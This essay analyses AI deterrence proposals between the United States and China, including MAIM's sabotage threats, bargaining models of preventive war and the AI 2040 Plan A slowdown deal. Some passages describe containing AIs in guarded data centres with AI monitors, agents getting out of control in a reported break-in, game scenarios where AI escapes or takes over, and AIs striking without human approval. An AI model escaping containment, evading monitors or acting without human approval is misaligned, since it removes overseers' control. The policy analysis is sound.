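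Several measures are meant to keep Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) stable. States would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance and keep discussing which projects they consider intolerable. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that states should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a race. MAIM would leave each country's data centres exposed to sabotage, just as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left each country's cities exposed to retaliation.

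Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will hold for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification, such as checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They doubt that governments will accept such measures without a strong reason, and they think fear of sabotage could be one. Ending the standoff would thus require another agreement, which states would have to negotiate while preparing to attack each other's computers.

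### The commitment problem

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a promise by the leading state not to use superintelligence against anyone would not reassure its rivals. In their example, Russia would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States. Their argument draws on an older puzzle about why states fight at all.

War is costly, so there should always be a peaceful division of whatever is in dispute that leaves both sides better off than fighting would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, found essentially two reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree on one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to the bargain, which is called the commitment problem. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks both reasons apply to superintelligence,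 especially the commitment problem. Because of this problem, a declining state may attack a rising one now to avoid being exploited later, as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains.

Powell (2006) shows when this leads to war. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period, forever. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, and war would destroy a share d of the value. Each state values each period at b times the one before, where b is below 1, so the whole stream is worth 1 + b + b² + …, or 1/(1 − b). Fighting now is therefore worth p(1 − d)/(1 − b) to the declining state.

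If it waits, its chance of winning falls by D. The most that the rising state can hand over in the meantime is everything produced in the current period, which is worth 1. After that, the declining state can count only on what it could win by fighting with its reduced strength. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + b(p − D)(1 − d)/(1 − b).

It attacks if fighting now is worth more than this. Multiplying both values by (1 − b) and rearranging gives

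p(1 − d) − b(p − D)(1 − d) > 1 − b.

The left side is the advantage of fighting now rather than next period, and the right side is the most the rising state can offer in return for the delay.

Suppose p = 0.6, d = 0.2 and b = 0.9. If the declining state's chance of winning is about to drop by 0.4, the left side is 0.48 − 0.144 = 0.336, which is more than 0.1, so the state attacks. If the drop is only 0.04, the left side is about 0.077 and the state stays at peace. Whether the state attacks in this model therefore depends on how fast it declines. If it lost 0.04 in each of ten successive periods, it would end up just as weak as if it had lost 0.4 at once, but it would never be better off attacking.

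The threshold for war depends on which state has more bargaining power later. The formula assumes that the rising state will concede as little as possible, which with these numbers puts the threshold at a drop of about 0.07. In Powell's own version, the declining state makes the offers even after it has weakened, and the threshold is about 0.32. In both versions, a drop of 0.4 is enough for war and a drop of 0.04 is not.

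Speed also doesn't matter if war is destructive enough. With the same p and b, a war that destroyed more than five-sixths of the value would not be worth starting even for a state that expected to have no chance later. A nuclear war would probably be that destructive. A cyberattack on a data centre would destroy far less, so a government might choose one even when it would never choose war. But in the model, fighting settles the dispute for good. A sabotaged company can rebuild, and its rival then has to decide whether to attack again.

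The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro also argued that states usually bring about large, rapid shifts in power by investing in weapons. If a rival can see the investment, its threat to attack deters the state from investing, and nobody has to fight. This favours MAIM. But if a state can hide what it is doing, its rival may attack on suspicion, even when there is nothing to find.

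### How far superintelligence would shift power

The formula predicts war only if leaders expect a large drop in their own strength. Fearon himself doubts that AI would cause one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that a country with the most advanced AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

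Fearon's reason is that the defender has many ways to respond. It can disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks, use decoys or choose its methods of attack at random. If the attacker's missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's cities, much as gangs smuggle drugs. The attacker would need an enormous number of things to go right on the first attempt, with no realistic way to test the plan. Fearon worries more about terrorists with AI-designed weapons than about a disarming strike.

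Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same collection, points out that governments act on their beliefs about AI. A leader who wrongly expected a disarming strike could still attack to prevent it. Fearon's argument may therefore make war less likely only to the extent that officials in Washington and Beijing accept it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) sets out the conditions that would make such an attack more or less likely. Experts disagree widely about the overall risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks near the high end and Burdette near the low end.

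The size of the gap between rivals' AI capabilities probably matters more than when one of them reaches superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that China is unlikely to stop being a great power if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. On this view, a one-week lead is no reason for war unless the leading country can turn it into a much longer one.

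### RAND's objections and the replies

Three RAND researchers, including Michael Mazarr and Iskander Rehman, criticised *Superintelligence Strategy* soon after it appeared. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the criticism, and five months later Mazarr restated it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026).

He thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects are very vulnerable. Their data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most companies have lax security, and other states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government could fix these weaknesses only by spending time and money it would otherwise spend on the race.

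The two sides have different attacks in mind. Destroying a country's AI industry might take hundreds of strikes, but ruining one training run might delay its leading project. The reply is convincing that sabotage could delay a project, but less convincing that it could stop one permanently, because the developers would still have their knowledge and could move the work to other data centres.

A second objection is that MAIM has no clear threshold for an attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems design their successors with full autonomy rather than help human researchers. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring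 a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

A government can tell when its power grid has failed, but it is harder to tell when a company in a rival state has moved from AI-assisted research to autonomous research, because the change happens inside the company and both may use the same chips. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the designers of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) acknowledge. David Abecassis of MIRI, who tested the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM*, also objected that recursive self-improvement might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years, and that better monitoring would let states set earlier thresholds.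 Their reply is reasonable, but that monitoring does not exist yet, and until it does the threat depends mainly on espionage.

The RAND researchers also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. They argued that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals wreck it, so it may as well keep going. If it finishes before the attack, it may even be able to prevent the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. The threat would push that state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on defences. If the state rejected all talks, its rivals would learn how hostile it was.

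Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and that the state gets nothing if it stops or if its project is destroyed. Racing is then worthwhile if there is any chance of success. If an attack would also cause other damage worth 20, racing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 20/120, or about 17%. If a deal also offers the state benefits worth 50 for stopping, the threshold rises to 70/120, or about 58%. The threat works much better when combined with a reward, and Mueller lists rewards and reassurance, along with defence and retaliation, as ways to avert attacks on AI projects.

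Mazarr worries most that MAIM could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's projects so anxiously that a misreading starts a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger. Without MAIM, they argue, rivals would still fear each other but would have no agreed warnings or channels for discussing what they saw. They also argue that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence.

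They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but it is less clear whether a declared policy of sabotage would reduce it. Talks and gradual warnings might, but the policy would also require each country to keep hidden access to the other's AI systems, ready for use at short notice. A country that discovered this access during a tense week could easily mistake it for the start of an attack. If deterrence failed in this way, two nuclear powers would be attacking each other's infrastructure. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, accepts the threat of force as a last resort, but only as a penalty for breaking well-defined safety and security standards. States would then have a better idea of how to avoid an attack.

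The last objection, from Mazarr, is that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the peace in the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the difference. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which depend on pre-emption rather than retaliation. MAIM therefore needs no secure second strike, and it can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage.

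This argument keeps MAIM consistent but removes its best historical evidence, since the long nuclear peace does not show that standing threats of pre-emption are safe. Iran is also a poor guide to a US-China standoff, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, would make attacks on AI projects less tempting and less effective. It has four elements:

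1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others.
2. The United States collects much better intelligence on AI progress abroad, and on accidents and misuse, so that it can tell which capabilities are advancing fastest and who is behind an attack.
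3. It keeps investing in AI and its uses so that it does not fall decisively behind.
4. It makes its AI industry and the rest of society resilient. It disperses and defends data centres, protects infrastructure such as power and water, and prepares to keep working during a disruption.

Mazarr considers the fourth element the most important because a country that can survive an attack and retaliate has less reason to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

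This conflicts directly with MAIM. If the United States moved its best computers into bunkers, China would have to decide whether this was a stabilising defence, as Mazarr could argue, or preparation for a bid for dominance, as Hendrycks could. Better protection would help most if China could also see that the protected computers were not running an intelligence recursion, which again requires verification. The third element has a similar problem, because a rival can mistake investment meant to avoid falling behind for an attempt to get ahead.

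The first element faces the commitment problem. Patell and Guest study a related promise, that the United States would not threaten the survival of other states even if AI gave it the power to do so. They identify two obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country with overwhelming power, and the people or intentions behind the promise may change. The second obstacle applies to any promise made before January 2029, when a new American president takes office.

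In Patell and Guest's simplest model, a public promise restrains an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. Other countries also can't infer the state's intentions from the promise, because an aggressive government would make it too, then break it once it was strong enough. Patell and Guest therefore look for promises that are physically hard to break. The specifications that govern AI systems' behaviour could require them to respect other countries' sovereignty. Weapons could be designed not to work inside an adversary's territory. More speculatively, evidence of an American first strike could automatically shut down important military data centres. All of these need technology that other countries can trust, and the United States might build new systems without the restrictions.

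An imperfect promise can still help. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 40% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50% chance that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 10%. Measures that halved the last probability would reduce the combined risk to 5%, which might be too low to justify a war. If Beijing were nearly certain of all three, the same measures would still leave a risk of nearly 50%.

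### Gradual progress and the pace of 2026

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" over a fairly long time. Progress would be uneven, so neither country would gain an advantage in everything at once, and scientific discoveries would take years to become weapons or products. He also wrote that Chinese experts seemed to see the competition as gradual. If he is right, power shifts only slightly in each period, and the formula predicts peace with little need for threats of sabotage.

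Mazarr also predicted that dangerous but limited incidents, including AI systems causing harm on their own, might begin within months. The break-in at Hugging Face five months later fits that prediction, since OpenAI's agents got out of control without giving any country an advantage.

The speed of progress fits his argument less well, because a transition made of small steps can still be quick. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, which suggests that the incremental steps are already coming faster. Hacking ability, which matters directly to sabotage, had also advanced enough by August for OpenAI to cite it as a reason for pausing some training. Neither is evidence of a sudden leap to superintelligence.

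Fast progress does not by itself upset the balance if both countries advance together, and the best Chinese models were only some months behind the American ones. But even if China stayed the same number of months behind, faster progress would widen the gap in power. If a capability doubles every year, a country six months behind has a rival about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every three months, the rival is four times as capable. Such a gap would be most dangerous in AI research, where the leader could use it to move further ahead.

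Slow progress also has risks. Sarah Kreps, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, argues that the greatest danger is a long period when governments cannot tell how advanced their rivals are, and she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Gradual change reduces the commitment problem but leaves more time for misjudgements, which Fearon identified as the other cause of war. Resilient Equilibrium therefore depends on good intelligence even if Mazarr's forecast is correct.

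If he is wrong and an intelligence recursion begins, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. MAIM is designed for that case, but a fast recursion would also leave very little time for its threats to work. Each country can start protecting its hospitals, power grids and water systems without the other's consent, and the case for doing so does not depend on either forecast.

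## A verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that fear of sabotage will restrain rivals until they can agree on inspections. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in July 2026, begins with that agreement. In its year-by-year story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's post announcing the plan.

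Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that readers should treat everything in the story except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would happen if governments adopted them. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they naturally would, even if that means cheating. The story therefore tests the deal against a selfish China but not against an ordinary American government, which is a serious gap because the United States withdrew from three of the five lapsed nuclear agreements.

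### From the deal to the handover

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the new president's options: a deal with China, sabotage of China's projects, using up the American lead to work on safety, an all-out race, or a complete shutdown, called Plan S. The president chooses the deal.

| Period | Rule | What ends the stage |
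|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Both countries declare their computing hardware and stop training new models for about six months | Monitoring equipment is in place |
| Early 2030s | Companies publish their research and train stronger models, up to a ceiling that both governments raise together | AI matches the best human experts |
| From about 2035 | Nobody builds anything more capable | Researchers are confident that AI systems share human goals |
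| 2040 | Governments give such systems the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers | Final stage |

Under the deal, each government regulates its own AI companies, and no single body regulates them all. The companies publish their training methods and a live log of activity in their research data centres, so outsiders can see what they are doing. They keep customers' conversations private, and they do not release model weights, so that terrorists cannot strip out the safeguards. If American experts see something dangerous in a Chinese company's log, the US government complains to the Chinese government. Most countries with AI programmes or chip factories join within a year or two, forming a group called the Consortium.

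During the pause from 2035, safety depends mainly on keeping the AI systems in guarded data centres they cannot escape. The outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Researchers use huge numbers of expert-level AIs to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals match human interests. If they have not solved it by 2040, the pause continues.

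The handover leaves everyday policy to human leaders. In Alexander's example, an AI in charge of the missiles would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. In the story, superintelligence follows almost at once, but he says this is only for narrative reasons and that the AIs should take until 2100 if they need to.

Change in this scenario is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. The economy grows by about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work. A "citizens' dividend" replaces their wages, rising from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. People who lose their jobs would therefore have much more reason to accept the change than England's farm labourers, who got nothing comparable when threshing machines took their winter work. But higher electricity bills were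 enough to turn American towns against data centres in 2026, and in this scenario voters would have to accept the end of most jobs within a decade. Kokotajlo expects people to be materially well off but finds the social effects hard to predict.

### Why the ceiling keeps moving

A complete freeze would be simpler to define, and Kokotajlo says he would welcome a more cautious approach if it could last. Alexander's main worry about going too slowly is that the deal would collapse before researchers finished. He cites the fates of the START treaties and the Iran deal, and concludes that the parties should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

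A longer slowdown also gives more time to anyone running a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government using only its hidden chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Legal AI can stay ahead of such a project if it keeps improving, but if it stops, the covert project can eventually catch up. Kokotajlo adds that legal projects should still move carefully, because a covert project would probably copy their methods.

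Better technology also makes enforcement harder. A model that needs a huge data centre today might need only a university's computers after several decades of progress in chips and algorithms, and inspectors could not watch every university. Alexander also points out that delay leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that safe AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

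In the project's modelling, the best length for the slowdown was close to ten years. Kokotajlo would lean towards Plan S if he were convinced that governments could keep a deal going for decades. He also wants the benefits of AI, and told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers".

The moving ceiling has a political disadvantage, though, because the United States and China must agree again each time it rises, while a freeze requires one large decision.

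### Finding the chips

The deal depends on each government knowing where the other's AI chips are. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or places under strong influence from one of the two. Inspectors in the factories would check that every new chip went to a licensed data centre.

Most existing chips sit in data centres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide. Investigators would trace the others through the sales records of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. If a country owned ten million, 150,000 would still be missing.

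In the story's covert project, the Chinese Communist Party fills a site beneath a hydroelectric power station with smuggled chips. The story gives the project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China might try anyway, since the deal would slow the United States whether or not the secret project succeeded. That is a fair criticism, though China would be much less dangerous if it only hoped to slow the United States than if it expected to win.

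Kokotajlo argues that people who fear a small covert project could succeed should be even more afraid of having no deal. If 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could do it in a few months with the chips they own now. This is a good argument for wanting an agreement, but it gives no reason to expect the agreement to hold.

Smuggling could also prevent a deal even if both governments were honest. If Chinese buyers have smuggled in chips that their own government cannot locate, Beijing could not prove its good faith. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

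The monitoring equipment is at an early stage. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, which about 40 people attended. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project itself says core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule, yet the story has the system running worldwide in about three years. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Without this equipment, governments could send people to check by hand that the chips were switched off. That would work immediately, but nobody could use the chips for 6 to 18 months while engineers built something better.

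### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

A growing stock of hardware would speed up any race that followed the deal's collapse, so the plan lets each side destroy the hardware the other has built since the deal began. This is called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Zvi Mowshowitz describes it as a version of MAIM in which the two governments would agree on the threat beforehand and design their data centres to be easy to disable.

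Chips in new American data centres would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from China, and new Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, in case someone found a way around the codes. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, though the owners would presumably destroy their chips first to stop the other side from using them. Both countries would then have roughly the hardware they had before the deal, without either having attacked the other's territory.

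This is meant to make the plan fail safely. Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal collapsed, the world would be no worse off than if there had never been a deal.

The host countries might refuse. One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada were chosen because it is a soft target. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected data centres even though there was no prospect of a foreign army seizing them. Kokotajlo answers that the parties could choose another host, and that a country like Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might welcome the money and influence. But a host with soldiers next to the data centres could also threaten to destroy them, so the two governments would have to bargain over how much power to give the host.

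### The danger of extra hardware

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, objects that the plan would make things worse if this safeguard failed, and compares the new data centres to dry tinder. By the AI Futures Project's own estimates, the stock of AI hardware grows about fivefold a year (10^0.7) from 2030 to 2033, a total increase of roughly a hundredfold. It then grows roughly another hundredfold by 2040, through one more year at that rate and six years at 10^0.2 a year.

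The project estimates that each tenfold increase in hardware would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If so, an explosion that would take time T with 2030 hardware would take about T/5ˣ after x tenfold increases.

| When the deal breaks down | Hardware compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
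| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

The 14-hour figure is very uncertain. The project's range for growth after 2033 is 10^0.1 to 10^0.3 a year. That range alone would put the length of the explosion between about 5 and 37 hours. The fivefold rule may also fail over so large an increase, since some research steps take time no matter how many chips are available. But even if the explosion took a hundred times longer, it would be over in about two months.

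Algorithmic advances would accumulate too. Companies could study new methods but would have to publish them, and the Consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once. Davidson expects this to strengthen the temptation to start an intelligence explosion before a rival does, and the number of companies and countries able to start one would grow throughout the 2030s.

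How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were coming anyway and were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. If a hardware shortage would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10%, the deal could create a new danger.

### Whether anyone would destroy the compute

The safeguard might fail if inspectors took several days to notice a violation, because the explosion could already be over by then. A cheating government could also copy its models elsewhere, disable the codes and send troops to protect its data centres. Kokotajlo thinks that the public logs would expose a violation much faster than monthly inspections would, but a determined government would attack the logging system first.

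Davidson worries more that the injured government would choose not to act. Fear of retaliation deters the attacker in a nuclear standoff, but under this plan it would protect the cheat, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. The injured government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By the later 2030s those would make up most of the physical economy.

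Suppose that losing control of AI, or losing to a rival, would do a government 100 units of harm. Destroying the compute would do it 10 units of harm in 2031, when fewer industries depend on AI, and 50 in 2037. If destruction removed the danger completely, it would be worthwhile when the chance of disaster was above 10% in 2031 and above 50% in 2037. If the cheating side had already copied its models, so that destruction only halved the danger, the threshold would be 20% in 2031, and destruction would never be worthwhile in 2037. The threat to destroy the compute therefore becomes less credible as the compute becomes more dangerous.

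The threat would also restrain China more than the United States. In the story, the United States has 35% of the world's AI hardware by 2040 and China has 20%. Each country keeps a reserve that the other cannot destroy, about the size of its stock before the deal, and the American reserve is ten times as large as the Chinese one. If the United States cheated and China responded by destroying the compute outside the reserves, China would go from more than half as much hardware as the United States to a tenth as much.

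Kokotajlo accepts that destroying data centres would be enormously expensive and says that it should be, because governments would otherwise threaten to do it over tariffs. They would use ordinary diplomatic pressure for smaller disputes, and would be more likely to stop a project the more it frightened them.

Kokotajlo also accepts that a bluff could fail. In his example, a new American president who favours AI lets companies begin an intelligence explosion because they have a plausible argument that it is safe. Other governments are uneasy but hope for the best, because they are not frightened enough to wreck their economies. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than today's situation, because experts would have had several years to study and criticise the argument. His reply works only if governments can judge the danger fairly well, and he considers misjudgement by regulators the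 most likely way for the whole plan to fail.

Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres whenever they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat credible but remove the people who might recognise a false alarm, as officers did with the mistaken warnings of nuclear attack in 1979 and 1983.

### Improving the software first

Davidson would prefer to ban new data centres and chip factories at the start and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal collapsed, rivals would still need time to build the hardware for a very fast intelligence explosion. Governments could also add data centres later if necessary, whereas closing thousands of profitable ones would be much harder.

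Kokotajlo acknowledges that his alternative has drawbacks. Software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does. He would address this with better security and with methods that work only on very large or specialised systems. Larger models may also be safer than cleverer ones. With plenty of hardware, a company can use a model that reasons in readable text, even if a model with unreadable internal reasoning would be more efficient. He gives the example of a safety method that needs ten times as much computing. If hardware grew quickly, a company could have enough computing for it within a year or two, but without new hardware, using the method would slow the company's work tenfold.

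Kokotajlo calls the proposal "a very reasonable alternative", but he prefers his own because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Hardware is easier to destroy than knowledge, but that matters little if no government would dare to do it. The threat to destroy it looks least credible late in the 2030s, when the stock of hardware would be largest. Davidson's order is therefore safer to start with, unless covert projects turn out to be more dangerous than the AI Futures Project expects.

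### The authors' odds

Friedman reports that individual authors gave Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening. The range in the late July 80,000 Hours interview is 5 to 20%, but it includes "something like" Plan A as well as the plan itself. Kokotajlo also discussed with Lawfare why he had already changed his estimate. He told 80,000 Hours that even if governments adopted the plan, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

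The authors estimate a 48% chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, a deal made in 2029 has a 68% chance of surviving intact to the pause in 2035 and a 49% chance of surviving intact to 2040. The widest range for the chance of adoption is 3 to 20%, so the chance that governments adopt the deal and still have it intact in 2040 is between about 1.5% and 10%.

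These numbers are judgements that the project's methods can inform but not settle. The project's team wrote the plan using scenario scrutiny and has run about 100 tabletop games. Only about ten began with the United States and China willing to make such a deal, and those went much better on average than the others. But in roughly two of them, the governments restricted hardware without opening up research, so few people could study the AI systems and safety work hardly advanced. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and AI took over.

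Two failures in ten games are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the games are more useful for showing how the deal might fail than how often. They also assume that the two countries reach a deal, which is the hardest step. In the ordinary games, players who agreed to shut AI down usually did so only after a superintelligent AI had escaped.

Kokotajlo has two main worries about the deal. It might break down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan, in which case everyone would know. Or regulators might approve a dangerous system by mistake, and the deal would appear to be working normally until it was too late. He thinks this mistake is most likely in the early years, before regulators have gained experience.

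### Who settles disputes

Countries that can destroy each other's data centres need ways to settle smaller disputes, and the plan provides hardly any. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, discusses an example from the story. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators approve the research, but American regulators think it is dangerous because a system could gain new abilities after passing its safety tests. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they shout, bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

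The essay argues that international agreements are supposed to reduce this kind of bargaining. Members of the World Trade Organization, for instance, accepted a dispute system that can reach results that power alone would not produce. The essay asks whether the plan, without a similar procedure, is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The omission may not be accidental, because a procedure that suited the United States would probably not suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

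Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. Even without any structure, he argued, open research and the threat of destruction would be a large improvement on the present. The essayist answered that governments might never sign such a deal, because they would be accepting a definite new danger to reduce an uncertain one. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but a panel of experts who disagreed with one another would have to decide whether an intelligence explosion had begun. A country that depended less on AI might also destroy everyone's hardware just to gain an advantage.

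The reply is enough to defend the plan as better than an open race, but it does not resolve the doubt about signing. The moving ceiling makes the problem worse because it guarantees frequent disputes. Friedman proposes starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, along with outside arbitration and notice periods for withdrawal. This would cover far less than Plan A at first, but the two governments could practise settling disputes before they could wreck each other's economies.

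### Whether the bargain would outlive its makers

The deal would almost certainly have to survive new leaders in both countries, since a president elected in 2028 must leave office by January 2037, three years before the handover, and Xi would turn 87 in 2040. Friedman argues that the plan treats a shared fear as if it were a bargain that each side would keep. Open research would let Chinese companies catch up, which makes the deal attractive to China and hard for the United States to accept. If the United States kept a decisive lead, China would see the deal as containment.

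Kokotajlo answers that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in hardware, and that diplomats could adjust the terms. However, the United States could not make its algorithms secret again after sharing them. If the deal collapsed, both countries might lose their new data centres, but China would keep everything it had learned from American companies. This is Davidson's other main worry about the plan, because China's industrial strength could then help it win the race that followed.

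China may also see no need for a deal. According to the critical essay, the American lead is about eight months, and a rising power is unlikely to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history over such a small gap. Kokotajlo agrees that Chinese leaders probably think time is on their side. He expects them to change their minds if they start to fear losing control of AI or realise that they cannot catch up. But he thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead.

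Friedman's strongest point is that an American president has limited power to promise a slowdown. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts can hear property claims, states influence construction, and the Senate must consent to a formal treaty. China can direct its companies more easily but is much less used to independent audits and open records. Friedman argues that the plan assumes each country has the strengths of both systems. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which are essential to making advanced chips, would also want something in return for joining.

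Kokotajlo replies that crises change what is politically possible. The Soviet Union and the United States became allies soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, although such an alliance had seemed absurd before. The Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to forcing Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. These examples show that governments can change course suddenly, which makes the deal easier to imagine. They give less reason to expect the deal to last, since the wartime alliance ended soon after the war and the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

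He does offer one reason for the deal to become more durable with time. Each year of growth would give both countries more to lose if they had to destroy their new data centres, so a new leader would have a strong motive to stay in. But the same growth would make a president less willing to carry out the threat against a country that cheated, so cheating could become easier.

A lasting deal could also do harm at home, because as AI took over more of the economy, the monitoring system could give governments access to most of what people did with AI. The critical essay points out that the two governments could keep the monitoring and quietly drop the promised privacy protections. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work if much more AI use were private, and that government surveillance would be an even greater danger in a race.

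### Regulating at home first

The researcher Richard Ngo, whom the project paid to criticise its drafts, thinks the plan pays too much attention to China. He expects AI to disrupt politics inside both countries well before superintelligence arrives. Republicans and Democrats would each fear that the other party would use AI against them, and the Chinese Communist Party would worry about its control over the population. Both governments might then become cautious for their own reasons. He also warns that continuing to describe AI as a race may help to create one.

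Zvi Mowshowitz also dislikes the language of a race, but he thinks most readers would dismiss a plan that ignored the distrust between Washington and Beijing. Larsen similarly defends the language on the grounds that officials already use it. But opinion among American voters supports Ngo. In September's AP-NORC poll, far more adults wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI than to competing with China.

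Kokotajlo now largely agrees with Ngo. He told 80,000 Hours that the plan was "too DC-brained", because it assumed that Americans would accept regulation only if China did the same. He now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. A government that had already held back its own companies would be more convincing in negotiations than one that was still racing.

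His tentative first step is a limit on how AI companies use their hardware. They now use perhaps half of it for research and training, and he would cap that share at 20%, leaving the rest to serve customers. Officials could enforce the cap without much expertise, because they would only need to know broadly what each data centre was doing. He guesses that progress would slow by 25 to 50%, so a year's progress would take 16 to 24 months. China might catch up a little, but not much, because its companies copy so many American ideas that they would slow down too. He would also give a court or a congressional committee power to check the president's decisions.

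Starting with a domestic law would also save time. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before the deal in the story begins. A domestic law would have to pass quickly to take effect before then. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would start only about three months before that date.

Even with domestic rules, the United States would still need an agreement with China, which could eventually reach superintelligence without copying American ideas. But the United States could take this first step without China's consent and without revealing anything it could not take back. If China refused to follow, Congress could raise the cap again, and the United States would have lost some months of its lead.

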